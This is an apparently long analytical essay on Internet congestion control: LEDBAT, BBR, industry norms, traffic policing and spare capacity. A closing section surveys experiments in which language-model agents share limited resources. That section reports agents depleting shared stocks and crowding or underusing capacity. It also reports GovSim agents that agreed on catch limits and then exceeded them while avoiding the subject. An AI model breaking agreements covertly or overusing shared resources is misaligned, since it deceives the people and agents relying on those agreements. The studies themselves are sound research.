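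LEDBAT tries to use only capacity that nobody else wants. The sender puts the time on each packet, and the receiver reports how long the packet took. The two clocks may disagree, but the error is the same for every packet, so it cancels out when the sender subtracts the lowest delay it has seen from the current one. The difference is the time packets spend in queues. The sender aims for a fixed target, which the standard caps at 100 milliseconds, and adjusts its window in proportion to the distance from it. On a path with a lowest delay of 20 milliseconds and the largest target and step size allowed, the window changes like this:

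| Current delay | Time in queue | Change per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0 ms | +1 packet |
| 70 ms | 50 ms | +0.5 packets |
| 120 ms | 100 ms | None |
| 170 ms | 150 ms | −0.5 packets |

LEDBAT never increases its window faster than Reno, and it also halves its window after a loss. When a Reno or CUBIC download pushes the queuing delay past 100 milliseconds, LEDBAT slows down and leaves the link to that download. LEDBAT has two known weaknesses. If the queue can hold only 60 milliseconds of traffic, the delay never reaches the 100-millisecond target, so LEDBAT keeps growing its window until packets are lost and competes much more like ordinary TCP. And a flow that starts while another LEDBAT flow already has packets queued may count that delay as part of the empty path's delay, add a further 100 milliseconds of queuing, and displace the older flow.

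This restraint was partly self-interested. A BitTorrent upload usually hurt the person running it first. Their web pages stopped loading, and they might then limit or close the program. The same reasoning applies to software updates, for which Apple and Microsoft have used versions of LEDBAT. Nobody is waiting for the update, but the computer's owner would notice a slow video call. Yielding is easier when the transfer isn't urgent, so LEDBAT's success is weak evidence of what a video service would do when its own customers are waiting.

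Companies have also made changes from which they had less to gain. Mishra, Sun and colleagues found that Google was running a version of BBRv1 that reacted more gently to loss than the published one, which Google intended as a step towards BBRv2. Yahoo Japan's server left slow start early and then sped up cautiously. Philip and colleagues recount that European regulators asked Internet services to reduce their sending rates while people worked from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Netflix and YouTube lowered their picture quality in Europe in March 2020. Yahoo Japan's caution may have been an accident, but the video companies slowed down at the regulators' request, for a limited time and under close public attention.

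### How the norm is kept

The IETF states the norm in two documents, both classed as Best Current Practice, its label for agreed advice. Under Floyd's principles from 2000, designers should include congestion control in anything that shares the Internet. RFC 9743, the 2025 guidance by Duke and Fairhurst, covers how to evaluate a new algorithm. Designers should show that the algorithm does not cause congestion collapse, long queues or heavy losses, and should test it against existing algorithms and with both short and long flows.

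Google put BBRv3 on its public servers in 2023, but the algorithm's specification, by Cardwell and others, was still an IETF draft in 2026.

Criticism after publication has had more visible effects. The popular press covered the 2019 publication of a model of BBRv1's fixed share, and Philip and colleagues believe that companies want to avoid such attention. They also describe an unspoken truce, in which each large company treats its competitors' traffic decently so that they will do the same. They know of no public dispute between service providers over an aggressive algorithm. They suggest this may be because a few large companies dominate Internet traffic and have all shown some commitment to sharing, and because US networks are less congested than those elsewhere. Nagle's view of small groups would lead one to expect a truce among a few companies that can observe each other, but the truce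 does not protect against a company that does not care about its reputation.

*Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the network conditions in which one algorithm does most harm to another. With 300 experiments, it found cases about as bad as those from a systematic sweep of 3,500. This makes it easier for critics to show when a designer has tested only convenient conditions, as Google did with a single CUBIC flow.

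The congestion safety audits that Philip and colleagues propose would have companies do some of this themselves. An audit has three parts:

1. The company names the kind of sharing it aims for and a minimum below which it accepts that something is wrong. For example, rivals running any of the five most common algorithms should keep at least 25% of their fair share.
2. It tests for this whenever it changes its software, and keeps the results.
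3. It promises to repair any reproducible failure within a set time, such as 180 days.

Mega would have failed or barely passed that example, judging by its effect on NewReno and CUBIC transfers in the Prudentia tests, but it would first have had to agree to an audit. Philip and colleagues mention laws, lawsuits and fair queueing by network operators as possible stronger remedies, but don't choose among them. The standards, the criticism and the audits all depend on persuading the sender, who can ignore them.

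### What the censuses miss

A census sorts servers by the name of their algorithm, but versions with the same name can differ greatly. Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare each have their own version of CUBIC in their QUIC software. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues list scores for how closely such versions match the one in Linux. LiteSpeed's CUBIC scores 0.95, Cloudflare's 0.08 and Mozilla's zero, yet Nebby labelled each of them CUBIC in more than three quarters of its tests. A census also misses settings such as the initial window, which is why Rüth and colleagues tested content providers' real traffic against known algorithms instead of just naming what the providers ran.

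Labeling each company with a single algorithm can also mislead, because 13.6% of sites in Nebby's measurements used different algorithms in different regions. Amazon's site ran CUBIC in Mumbai and BBRv1 everywhere else. *Learning Production-Optimized Congestion Control Selection for Alibaba Cloud CDN* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues) describes a system that selects an algorithm to suit local conditions. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes one that automatically adapts the algorithm itself to the service and the network. A census may be unable to match a sender that uses this second system to any algorithm in its collection, or may match it to a familiar one that it resembles only under the test conditions.

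In 2023, Google confirmed to the Nebby team that YouTube was running BBRv3, but the Prudentia researchers understood from their contacts at Google that it still used a form of BBRv1. Both could be true, because Nebby measured YouTube over TCP, while Prudentia used an ordinary browser, which may have connected over QUIC.

Censuses of web servers also leave out everything that clients send. They cannot detect a BitTorrent user's uploads or a private proxy running TCP Brutal. Meta reportedly uses the Copa algorithm only for uploads from its apps and, as expected, Nebby did not detect it on Facebook's servers. Browser makers can fill part of this gap. *A Browser's Perspective* (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026) presents anonymous measurements, including data on congestion control, from Firefox, which has about 200 million monthly users.

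An operator's intent is the hardest thing to infer from the algorithm a server runs. A small shop whose website runs BBR has probably never heard of BBR. Mishra, Sun and colleagues point out that customers of Google Cloud or Akamai may have changed algorithms without knowing, because the hosting company made the change for them. Netflix's engineers said they chose NewReno, the most old-fashioned algorithm on the list, because the software was mature. They did not mention consideration for other people's traffic.

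## How often the sender's choice still decides its share

An aggressive congestion control algorithm (CCA) takes bandwidth from other flows only when its flow shares a full link with them. Testbeds such as Prudentia create this situation deliberately, so they cannot show how often it occurs on the Internet. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) argues that it has become rare. The paper hypothesizes that competition between algorithms is no longer the main factor that sets a flow's rate in any common situation.

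### Three conditions for a contest

Two flows compete in this sense only if they share part of a path, the bottleneck is in that part, and they wait in the same queue there. Suppose two neighbours each download a file over a 50-megabit line, and both lines join a provider's link of 10 gigabits per second. Each download's bottleneck is its own line, so neither can slow the other. Even if the larger link filled up, a router with a separate queue for each customer would stop either download from taking the other's share. Two downloads in the same house usually meet all three conditions.

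The sender's choice of algorithm also matters only if both flows last long enough and can use enough bandwidth. Thousands of short page loads can overload a link and cause long queues and heavy losses, even though each one ends before its algorithm can adjust. Brown and colleagues call this congestion without contention. They interpret the 2014 dispute between Netflix and Comcast the same way. Each video stream needed a limited amount of bandwidth, but together the streams exceeded the capacity of the links between the two companies. The companies resolved the dispute with a commercial agreement and an upgrade.

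Most popular content now comes from servers inside the customer's own provider's network or directly connected to it, so transfers are most likely to compete for capacity on the customer's access line. For that to happen, one household would have to run several demanding transfers at once. Brown and colleagues accept that this happens, for example during software updates, but doubt that it happens often.

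The paper's argument about Wi-Fi is less convincing. It cites a finding that home Wi-Fi is often as much of a bottleneck as the access line, and concludes that flows are even less likely to compete on the access line. But flows that pass through the same Wi-Fi router may share a queue there, and would then compete at the router instead.

### What speed tests show

To check the hypothesis, Brown and colleagues used data from M-Lab, a project that publishes the results of speed tests people run on their own connections. They looked for flows whose throughput changed abruptly during the test, which could mean that a competitor had arrived or left. They first removed flows that were unlikely to have competed. For June 2023, the flows break down as follows:

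| Category | Flows |
|---|---|
| Too few data points to analyse | 5,761 |
| Limited by the application or the receiver | 4,008 |
| Probably on a cellular link | 90 |
| Remaining | 35 |
| Total | 9,894 |

The paper gives the total as 9,984, but the categories add up to 9,894. The 35 remaining flows are 0.8% of those with enough data, and most of them changed speed only a few times.

Brown and colleagues treat this as just initial evidence. The tests recorded only what happened with CUBIC and BBR, so they cannot show whether a more aggressive algorithm would have got a larger share. Many flows also had at least one abrupt change.

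The filters may also have removed flows that were competing, so the 35 that passed are not an estimate of how many competed. A flow counted as limited if the application or the receiver held it back even briefly. Speed tests try to fill the link, so it is surprising that 97% of the usable flows fell into this category. Many of them may have paused for a moment and run at the network's limit for the rest of the test. A flow counted as cellular if its round-trip time varied by at least 100 milliseconds, which a long queue on a home line can also cause. And a test that competes with a steady download from beginning to end may show no abrupt change.

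### Probing for competitors

A more direct method is to send a flow that slightly disturbs the link and see whether other traffic reacts. Nimbus, which Goyal, Narayan and colleagues introduced in *Elasticity Detection*, raises and lowers its sending rate in small, regular waves. Long transfers that compete for bandwidth send faster when Nimbus slows down and slower when it speeds up, so their rates vary at the same frequency. Short page loads and fixed-quality video hardly respond.

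Brown and colleagues tried this on an emulated link of 48 megabits per second, against five kinds of competing traffic, each for 45 seconds. Reno and BBR transfers reacted clearly more strongly than a video stream, short flows or traffic sent at a constant rate. They proposed running the probe as a speed test across the Internet, but nobody appears to have published results from such a survey.

Garcia, Sundberg and Brunstrom (2026), in *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing*, tested whether flows share a queue on Starlink, a satellite Internet provider with more than 8 million users. They started ten CUBIC transfers over a Starlink connection and added ten BBRv1 transfers after 30 seconds. If each flow had its own queue, all twenty would have got similar bandwidth. The BBR flows got much more than the CUBIC flows, so Garcia and colleagues conclude that all of one user's flows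 share a queue.

Brown and colleagues had expected satellite networks to isolate flows, so this result counts against part of their argument. The result doesn't show that one Starlink customer can take bandwidth from another, because all twenty flows belonged to the same user.

On Starlink, the choice of algorithm matters even when a flow has no competition. Garcia and colleagues cite a comparison in which a single CUBIC flow averaged less than a quarter of BBR's throughput. They suspect this is partly because Starlink drops the packet at the front of a full queue instead of the newest arrival. A website that switches to BBR for its Starlink customers may therefore gain mostly by using capacity that CUBIC would have left idle.

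### Limits that providers enforce

Whether customers can take bandwidth from each other depends on how much providers separate their traffic, and published accounts of this differ. Philip and colleagues say that most providers use FIFO queues. According to *Modelling the Performance of High Capacity Access Networks* (2023), schedulers in access networks generally divide capacity equally among active flows. Providers may also combine the two, giving each customer a speed limit and a FIFO queue for all of that customer's traffic. This would stop households from taking bandwidth from each other as long as the shared links behind them had room, but flows within a household could still do so.

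The most detailed count of policing is more than ten years old. *An Internet-Wide Analysis of Traffic Policing* (Flach, Papageorge and colleagues, 2017) examined a week of traffic from most of Google's content servers in September 2015, covering 277 billion packets sent to more than 28,400 networks. A policer drops nearly everything above its rate and almost nothing below it, without the rise in delay that precedes losses when a queue fills. In laboratory tests, the paper's method, which is based on these signs, recognised policing 93% of the time and correctly ruled it out more than 99% of the time when losses had other causes.

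| Region | Lossy responses policed | All responses policed | Loss rate without policing | Loss rate with policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 6.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 24.9% |
| Africa | 6.2% | 1.3% | 4.1% | 27.5% |
| Europe | 5.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| South America | 4.1% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| North America | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Australia | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 21.0% |

In this study, policing affected about 7% of lossy responses in Asia, the highest share of any region, but never more than 1.3% of all responses. A response is the server's answer to one web request, and it counts as lossy if it lost at least 15 packets. Brown and colleagues cite the study for the claim that policing occurs on 7% of measured paths, but that figure covers only lossy responses in Asia.

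Neither percentage measures how many customers have an enforced limit. The method does not count shapers, and it detects a policer only when traffic exceeds its limit, so many more customers could have had limits that their traffic seldom reached.

More recent sources describe policing as normal but do not measure how common it is. The network operator Mark Tinka (2023) wrote on a mailing list that policing at the edge of a network is "pretty standard", and *Analyzing Interaction Between CCAs and Traffic Policers* (Tahir, 2026) calls it widely used. Some limits apply only to certain applications. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) found providers treating some applications' traffic differently on 30 networks in seven countries. According to an IETF draft, mobile operators in several markets try to identify video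 and slow it down depending on the customer's data plan.

### Spare capacity

Brown and colleagues write that many providers upgrade their links to other networks early enough to keep traffic below 60% to 70% of capacity. They cite a 2012 paper about the history of one Internet exchange, but later figures are similar. Mark (2020), an operator on the same mailing list as Tinka, described starting an upgrade when a link reaches 50% and aiming to finish by 70%.

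International links have even more spare capacity on average. The research company TeleGeography estimated average use at 26% and peak use at 45% in both 2021 and 2022 (Data Centre Solutions, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*). Since then, capacity has grown by 23% a year and traffic by 24% (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). At those rates, peak use would have risen only to between 46% and 47% by 2026.

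Much international traffic also travels over private networks, where one company controls both the senders and the links. TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026) attributes almost three quarters of international bandwidth demand in 2024 to content and cloud companies. Google, for example, uses a central system to allot bandwidth on its private network among its own applications.

Averages can hide individual links that are full. Philip and colleagues report that many operators complain of fiercely contested links in the core of the Internet, and that outside researchers cannot measure how flows share them. Brown and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found no widespread, lasting congestion on links between access providers and the networks directly connected to them. That finding does not cover the last stretch to the customer, where one study in the conference proceedings *IMC '24*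 (2024) found that some packets wait much longer than usual and that these delays grow during busy evenings. Another study in the proceedings describes home Wi-Fi as an increasingly common bottleneck.

### Why cheating did not bring the Internet down

Senders could have ignored congestion control at any time since 1988, but the Internet has not had another breakdown like the one in 1986. Several explanations fit this record, and more than one may be true. For each explanation, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

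| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Few people change their default software | Many senders adopt aggressive software and the network still works |
| Sending too fast causes losses for the sender | Aggressive senders lose packets and still come out ahead |
| Most flows want little bandwidth | Long transfers keep shared links full without a collapse |
| Providers isolate customers from each other | On full links, shares depend on the algorithm and not on the customer's contract |
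| Providers add capacity in time | Links that are always full do not collapse either |
| Engineers follow a professional norm | Companies break the norm when it pays, and others accept or copy it |

Most computers run CUBIC and hardly anyone adjusts it, so default software explains the behaviour of ordinary users well. It explains less about the companies that send most of the traffic. Google and Akamai wrote their own algorithms, and many popular sites run BBR. The network kept working through this change, so it cannot depend on everyone keeping the default.

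Losses do restrain senders in some cases. When a policer drops 20% of a flow's packets, the server has to send 1.25 packets for each one it delivers. Flach and colleagues found that viewers of policed videos spent up to three times as long waiting for playback to resume as other viewers with the same throughput. Google therefore built policer detection into BBR. If BBR detects losses of at least 20% in two successive measuring periods with nearly the same throughput, it stays at or below that throughput for 48 round trips. Google also changed how Linux recovers from losses, because the old method could make a server send at twice the policed rate. The change lowered median loss rates by 10% to 20% and became part of Linux.

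This deterrent works because a policer drops only the offending customer's packets. In a FIFO queue shared with other customers, everyone's packets can be dropped, and an aggressive sender can still get a larger share, as BBRv1 did against CUBIC. The risk of losing its own packets therefore gives a sender a strong reason to hold back mainly where a provider already enforces a limit.

There is good evidence of limited demand, at least when counting by flows. Ahmad and Wu, in *Measuring characteristics of TCP connections at Internet scale*, sampled 1% of the TCP connections to Cloudflare's servers over nine days in October 2025, excluding those that failed or carried no web request. The median connection lasted 4.7 seconds and carried 12 packets from the server. With an initial window of ten packets, a server can send 12 in two round trips, so the congestion control algorithm has almost no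 opportunity to affect the sending rate.

Although most connections are short, a small share of them carries most of the packets. The average was about 240 packets per connection, but half of connections had no more than 12 and 90% had no more than 107. Even if all of these connections were as large as those limits allow, they would carry only about a fifth of all packets, so the largest tenth must carry at least about 80%. Brown and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which less than 40% of traffic was free of limits set by the application, the sending computer or the receiver. That supports their view that such limits are common, but the speed of a good deal of traffic may still depend on the network and the algorithm.

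Average household usage also hides the short periods when a line is full. The Syndeo Institute reproduces an industry estimate that the average broadband subscriber used 664 gigabytes a month in the second quarter of 2025, which is about 2 megabits per second if spread evenly. Philip and colleagues point out that a family of four with a 300-megabit-per-second line may never notice a problem, since a 4K video stream needs at most about 50 megabits per second. But one large download can still fill the line for several minutes.

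Such downloads also show that spare capacity cannot be the whole explanation. A long transfer from a fast server speeds up until it fills some link, usually the customer's own, and keeps it full until the transfer ends. Millions of links are full at any moment without collapsing, because the senders respond to congestion. Added capacity makes it less likely that unrelated users' flows will share a full link, but senders still need to respond to congestion.

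Isolating customers from one another doesn't remove the need for senders to slow down either. Flach and colleagues note that providers pay to carry packets across the Internet only for a policer to drop them at the end. If no sender slowed down, this waste could cause congestion collapse. Isolation explains only why aggressive algorithms have not crowded out other customers.

Brown and colleagues suggest that isolation may even have encouraged companies to develop more aggressive algorithms. In their 2024 paper, they write that the major companies no longer keep to TCP-friendliness and that others have put up little resistance. This is the strongest evidence against the professional norm, at least in its original form. Google's repairs to BBR and the video companies' restraint in 2020 support a looser norm, under which companies avoid doing serious harm once others have pointed it out. Mega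 did not change its service, so not every company follows even this looser norm.

The two papers share several authors but give advice that is hard to reconcile. The 2023 paper recommends that designers worry less about fairness if the hypothesis proves true. The 2024 paper warns that, without some framework for sharing bandwidth, companies could deploy ever more aggressive algorithms and damage the Internet by increasing congestion. Both could be right if contests are rare now but might become common later. Even so, the more completely networks already isolate customers from one another, the less they need a new framework.

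If isolation, spare capacity and small demands mostly determine how much bandwidth each sender gets, the Internet's record is weak evidence for voluntary compliance. Senders would seldom have had a chance to gain at a stranger's expense, so their good behaviour would not show how they act when they have one. The record would still show that senders reliably slow down when ignoring congestion would hurt their own transfers, but that takes much less goodwill than slowing down for a stranger's benefit.

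The early Internet is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it might seem, although its users relied on shared rules before commercial providers began to separate their customers' traffic. There were fewer users, many ran the same Berkeley software, and slow start made their own transfers faster. Today the clearest case in which flows aren't protected from each other is the queue inside a single household's connection. Prudentia found large imbalances under similar conditions, though operators apparently intended few of them. A household also has little reason to complain about cheating when both flows are its own.

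A protocol now in development could provide a cleaner test of voluntary compliance. The IETF's SCONE working group is standardising a way for a network to send a recommended maximum speed along with a flow's data (Ericsson, 2025). A video service could then choose a lower picture quality, so the network provider would not have to throttle the stream. If providers remove their own limits, anyone who can measure the streams will be able to see whether services follow a recommendation they could safely ignore. If providers keep a policer behind the recommendation, it will again be hard to tell whether services are complying by choice.

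## Experiments with AI agents sharing limited capacity

Researchers have deliberately given AI agents a chance that Internet senders seldom have, to gain at one another's expense. In these experiments, several language models share a limited resource. Each reads a text description of the situation and chooses how much to take, whether to ask for access, or which of two options to use. Many groups did badly. Some took more than the resource could sustain, some crowded together because similar models made the same choice, and some left capacity idle because no agent checked whether it was available again.

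### Emptying a shared stock

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but a stock that falls below five tons collapses permanently. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 double and refill it by the next month. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

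The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Most models never did, and several emptied the lake in the first month. If each agent had been a program that always took 10 tons a month, the resource would have survived every run and each agent would have collected 120 tons, while GPT-4o's agents averaged 66.

Greed does not explain most of this. The instructions favoured neither greed nor cooperation, and when Piatti and colleagues asked single models how much to harvest, with no group involved, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Adding one sentence that stated the sustainable limit and what would happen if everyone exceeded it made the resource last four months longer on average. But when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

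Newer models have a similar problem under scarcity. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 a shared energy reserve that renews itself. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply running and could not communicate with the others. All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the fastest rate of renewal. When demand exceeded that rate by 20%, early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate and the reserve soon fell below its most productive level, even though the agents could have cut some of their demand. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95% of the one before, but the agents behaved as if later rounds mattered much less than that.

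These results apply only partly to networks. Today's catch reduces a fishery's stock, but using a link now does not reduce how much it can carry in the next second. GovSim and the energy reserve therefore test patience and planning, which a TCP sender hardly needs.

A closer match is a game in which agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used a rule from Kelly's work, under which each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of all bids. The TCP connection game has the same formula, with connections in place of bids. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and get half the capacity, which is worth 1 to each, so each has a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, but the net gain rises to 0.9.

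Agents based on Google's Gemini Pro played the equilibrium when told to maximise the current round. They cooperated when given extensive guidance in a prompt that covered ten rounds, explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, and advised them to match low bids and punish high ones. With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see the others' individual bids, and seeing only the total was not enough. A TCP sender has even less information than the total.

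### Requesting one unit of a fixed capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource. They know the number of agents, the capacity and the recent totals. An agent scores +1 if it requests a unit and the total stays within capacity, or if it makes no request and the others exceed capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. The game is a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full.

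Mori and Johnson compared older or smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) with larger ones (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Their baseline was a group of agents that request at random, with a probability that makes average demand equal to capacity. For four agents and two units, that probability is one half. The third row of the table follows from the payoff rule and is not from their paper.

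| Four agents, two units | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Selfish players at equilibrium | 57% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

The coin-flip baseline assumes more restraint than the payoff rule encourages, because agents gain by requesting more than half the time. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that requests wins whenever at most one of them also requests, which happens half the time. An agent that stays out wins only if all three request, which happens one time in eight, so a selfish agent would request. If all four agents choose at random and none can gain by changing its odds, each requests about 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as competent selfish players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

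The evidence that larger models are worse is weak. Mori and Johnson concede that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. When three large-model agents shared one unit of capacity, personality alone moved overload from 25% when all were cautious to 89% when all were optimists.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. With four agents, an overload takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent joined an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent, large-model runs in a category whose average is 21%. Even if the category's 23 other agents had never joined an overload, its average would be at least 23%.

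*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) examined how the result depends on scarcity. Seven agents used tiny language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They did not know the capacity or the number of agents, and saw only how many had made requests in recent rounds. Each model predicted the number for the next round, and separate code turned that prediction into the agent's probability of making a request. "Intelligence" here refers to the sophistication of the population rather than the size of the models. The more sophisticated populations combined different models, adjusted their behaviour by trial and error and, in the most elaborate version, sorted themselves into groups.

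Independent random requests caused the least overload when there was less than about one unit of capacity for every two agents, and the sophisticated populations caused the least when there was more. The crossover came at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. With one unit for seven agents, the most sophisticated population overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, compared with 26% for random requests.

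The advantage when capacity was plentiful is smaller than it looks. The most elaborate population still requested only three or four units on average, so with six available, it avoided overload partly by leaving two or three idle. Random requests would have averaged six units and caused overload in about 34% of rounds.

The claim that sophistication makes things worse therefore holds only for Johnson's meaning of sophistication, and only when there are fewer than about half as many units as agents. Johnson cites the experiment with commercial models as confirmation, but its size comparison used two units for four agents, which is at the crossover.

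### Similar models on the same road

A group of agents can overload a resource even if none of them tries to take more than its share. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads over 60 rounds. A trip took 60 minutes if half the agents used the same road and 100 minutes if all of them did. Each agent received a record of its own last five trips and one of four daily messages. Every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react.

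| Daily message | Typical average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |
| Coin flips, for comparison | 60.8 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, leaving the recommended road nearly empty. Most of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone, so the split was not a Nash equilibrium. The pattern still held when the runs were extended to round 100.

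The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when five agents were warned and the rest saw yesterday's times, 71 when all 20 saw yesterday's times, and 95 when all 20 were warned. The warned agents avoided the emptier road and the others favoured it, so the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

The effect varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Neither reasoning nor a newer model reliably solved the problem. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its average under the warning fell from 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded one road even when given only the tip.

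Twelve groups of 20 people, who earned more for shorter trips, did much better, averaging about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The overall average was 71 minutes, compared with 96 for an all-agent group, but the people got most of the benefit. Unlike an aggressive TCP sender, they gained without taking anything from the others, because the agents had left a good road empty.

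*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows one way that copies of a model can end up making the same choice. In the experiment, groups of four agents did best if about a third of them took part in a task. The agents could not communicate, but each prompt included a long identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a fraction of its maximum value and take part if it was below one third. With separate random identifiers, this method worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents saw the same identifier, about 90% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

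Instructing the agents to choose independently and at random reduced this agreement, but more than 60% of the groups were still unanimous. Distinct identifiers did not always help. Many systems build identifiers from the current time, so those created together start with the same digits. Agents with such identifiers took part about 95% of the time, because every value was below the threshold. Giving each agent a private random number solved the problem.

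Agents can also do worse as a group when they see what others do. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran groups of ten identical agents through six games and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. More information tended to lower the group's score in the three games where private and shared interests conflicted, including El Farol, but not in the other three. The pattern is suggestive but comes from only six games and one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

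### Capacity that nobody tests

Groups can also waste capacity by using too little of it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish within four rounds and could send it to server A or B. B could complete two jobs per round. A was down for two rounds and then recovered, with room for six jobs, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still showed A as unavailable.

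To isolate the decision to try A, the researchers fixed the first two rounds so that every agent had used only B. Twelve jobs were unfinished when A recovered. Without a hint that A might recover, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. A 69-word description of how A's capacity could change had almost no effect when the status report was compact. When the report was more detailed and marked its figures as delayed, Luna chose A 58% of the time and Haiku chose it 99% of the time.

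The next test showed agents a record of one successful request to A, which proved that A was working. Nine jobs remained, and in the one round left, A could handle six and B could handle two. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so B stood idle and they completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. A simple program that assigned seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed all eight that the servers could handle.

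Private numbers helped here too, even though the agents had no instructions for using them. Sol and Gemini both completed 7.25 jobs on average when the nine agents in a group had different numbers, but Sol completed only 5.1 when all nine had the same number. Haiku sent every job to A in both cases.

A TCP sender can find new capacity without a hint or a status report because additive increase makes it keep testing for more. Suppose a Reno sender has filled a path that holds 12 packets, and an upgrade lets the path hold 48. The sender fills the larger path after 36 round trips, or 1.8 seconds if the RTT is 50 milliseconds. Even when a path fails completely, the sender resends a packet whenever its timer runs out, so it can discover that the path works again.

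The agents had a harder choice than a TCP sender, though. A Reno sender risks one extra packet among many, but each agent had one job and one request per round, so trying A meant giving up its chance at B. That chance was one in six if the other eleven agents also chose B. The agents' basic instructions also did not mention that a failed server could recover. A TCP sender does not have to decide whether to test for capacity, because Jacobson and Karels built the test into the rule.

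### What AIMD can and cannot correct

The experiments involve three kinds of failure, and AIMD deals with them very differently.

| Failure | Example | What AIMD does |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate over-use | The greedy newcomer in GovSim | Makes compliant senders give way to the one that refuses |
| Synchronised choices | Agents crowding one road or server | Lets senders that slow down together still share the link |
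| Failure to probe | Agents ignoring the recovered server | Makes every sender keep testing for more capacity |

Under AIMD, flows that lose packets together also slow down together, so they can still synchronise. But they all keep sending, so the group does not jump from one extreme to the other. The agents had only all-or-nothing choices. AIMD also sets a sender's speed, not its route, so it would not have helped the drivers choose a road.

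These benefits depend on the senders running AIMD. An agent that tested server A regularly would have discovered that it had recovered, but if the others had learned of this and all switched to A, they would have crowded it again. If some senders never slow down, those that do will lose capacity to them. Software between the agents and the service can avoid this problem by applying AIMD itself, as the program by Agyemang and colleagues does to the number of requests the agents have open at once. The program also pauses agents when a service reports that less than a tenth of their allowance remains. It works without the agents' cooperation, so its success would not show whether they comply voluntarily.

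The evidence for deliberate over-use is weaker than the word "tragedy" suggests. Piatti and colleagues told the newcomer to be selfish, and the energy agents were told to protect only their own supply. GovSim's agents often agreed on catch limits, and one that caught more than the others usually avoided the subject, which looks more like knowingly breaking the agreement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) also describes an earlier experiment in which reasoning models contributed less to a common fund and avoided paying to punish others. But none of these studies measured how often agents exceed a clear speed limit when they can profit from doing so.

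### From small games to deployed agents

Readers can fairly object that some of these studies are dated. GovSim tested models that companies have long since replaced, and Johnson's models were far smaller than today's commercial ones. The objection does not apply to the server experiment, which used several models from late 2026.

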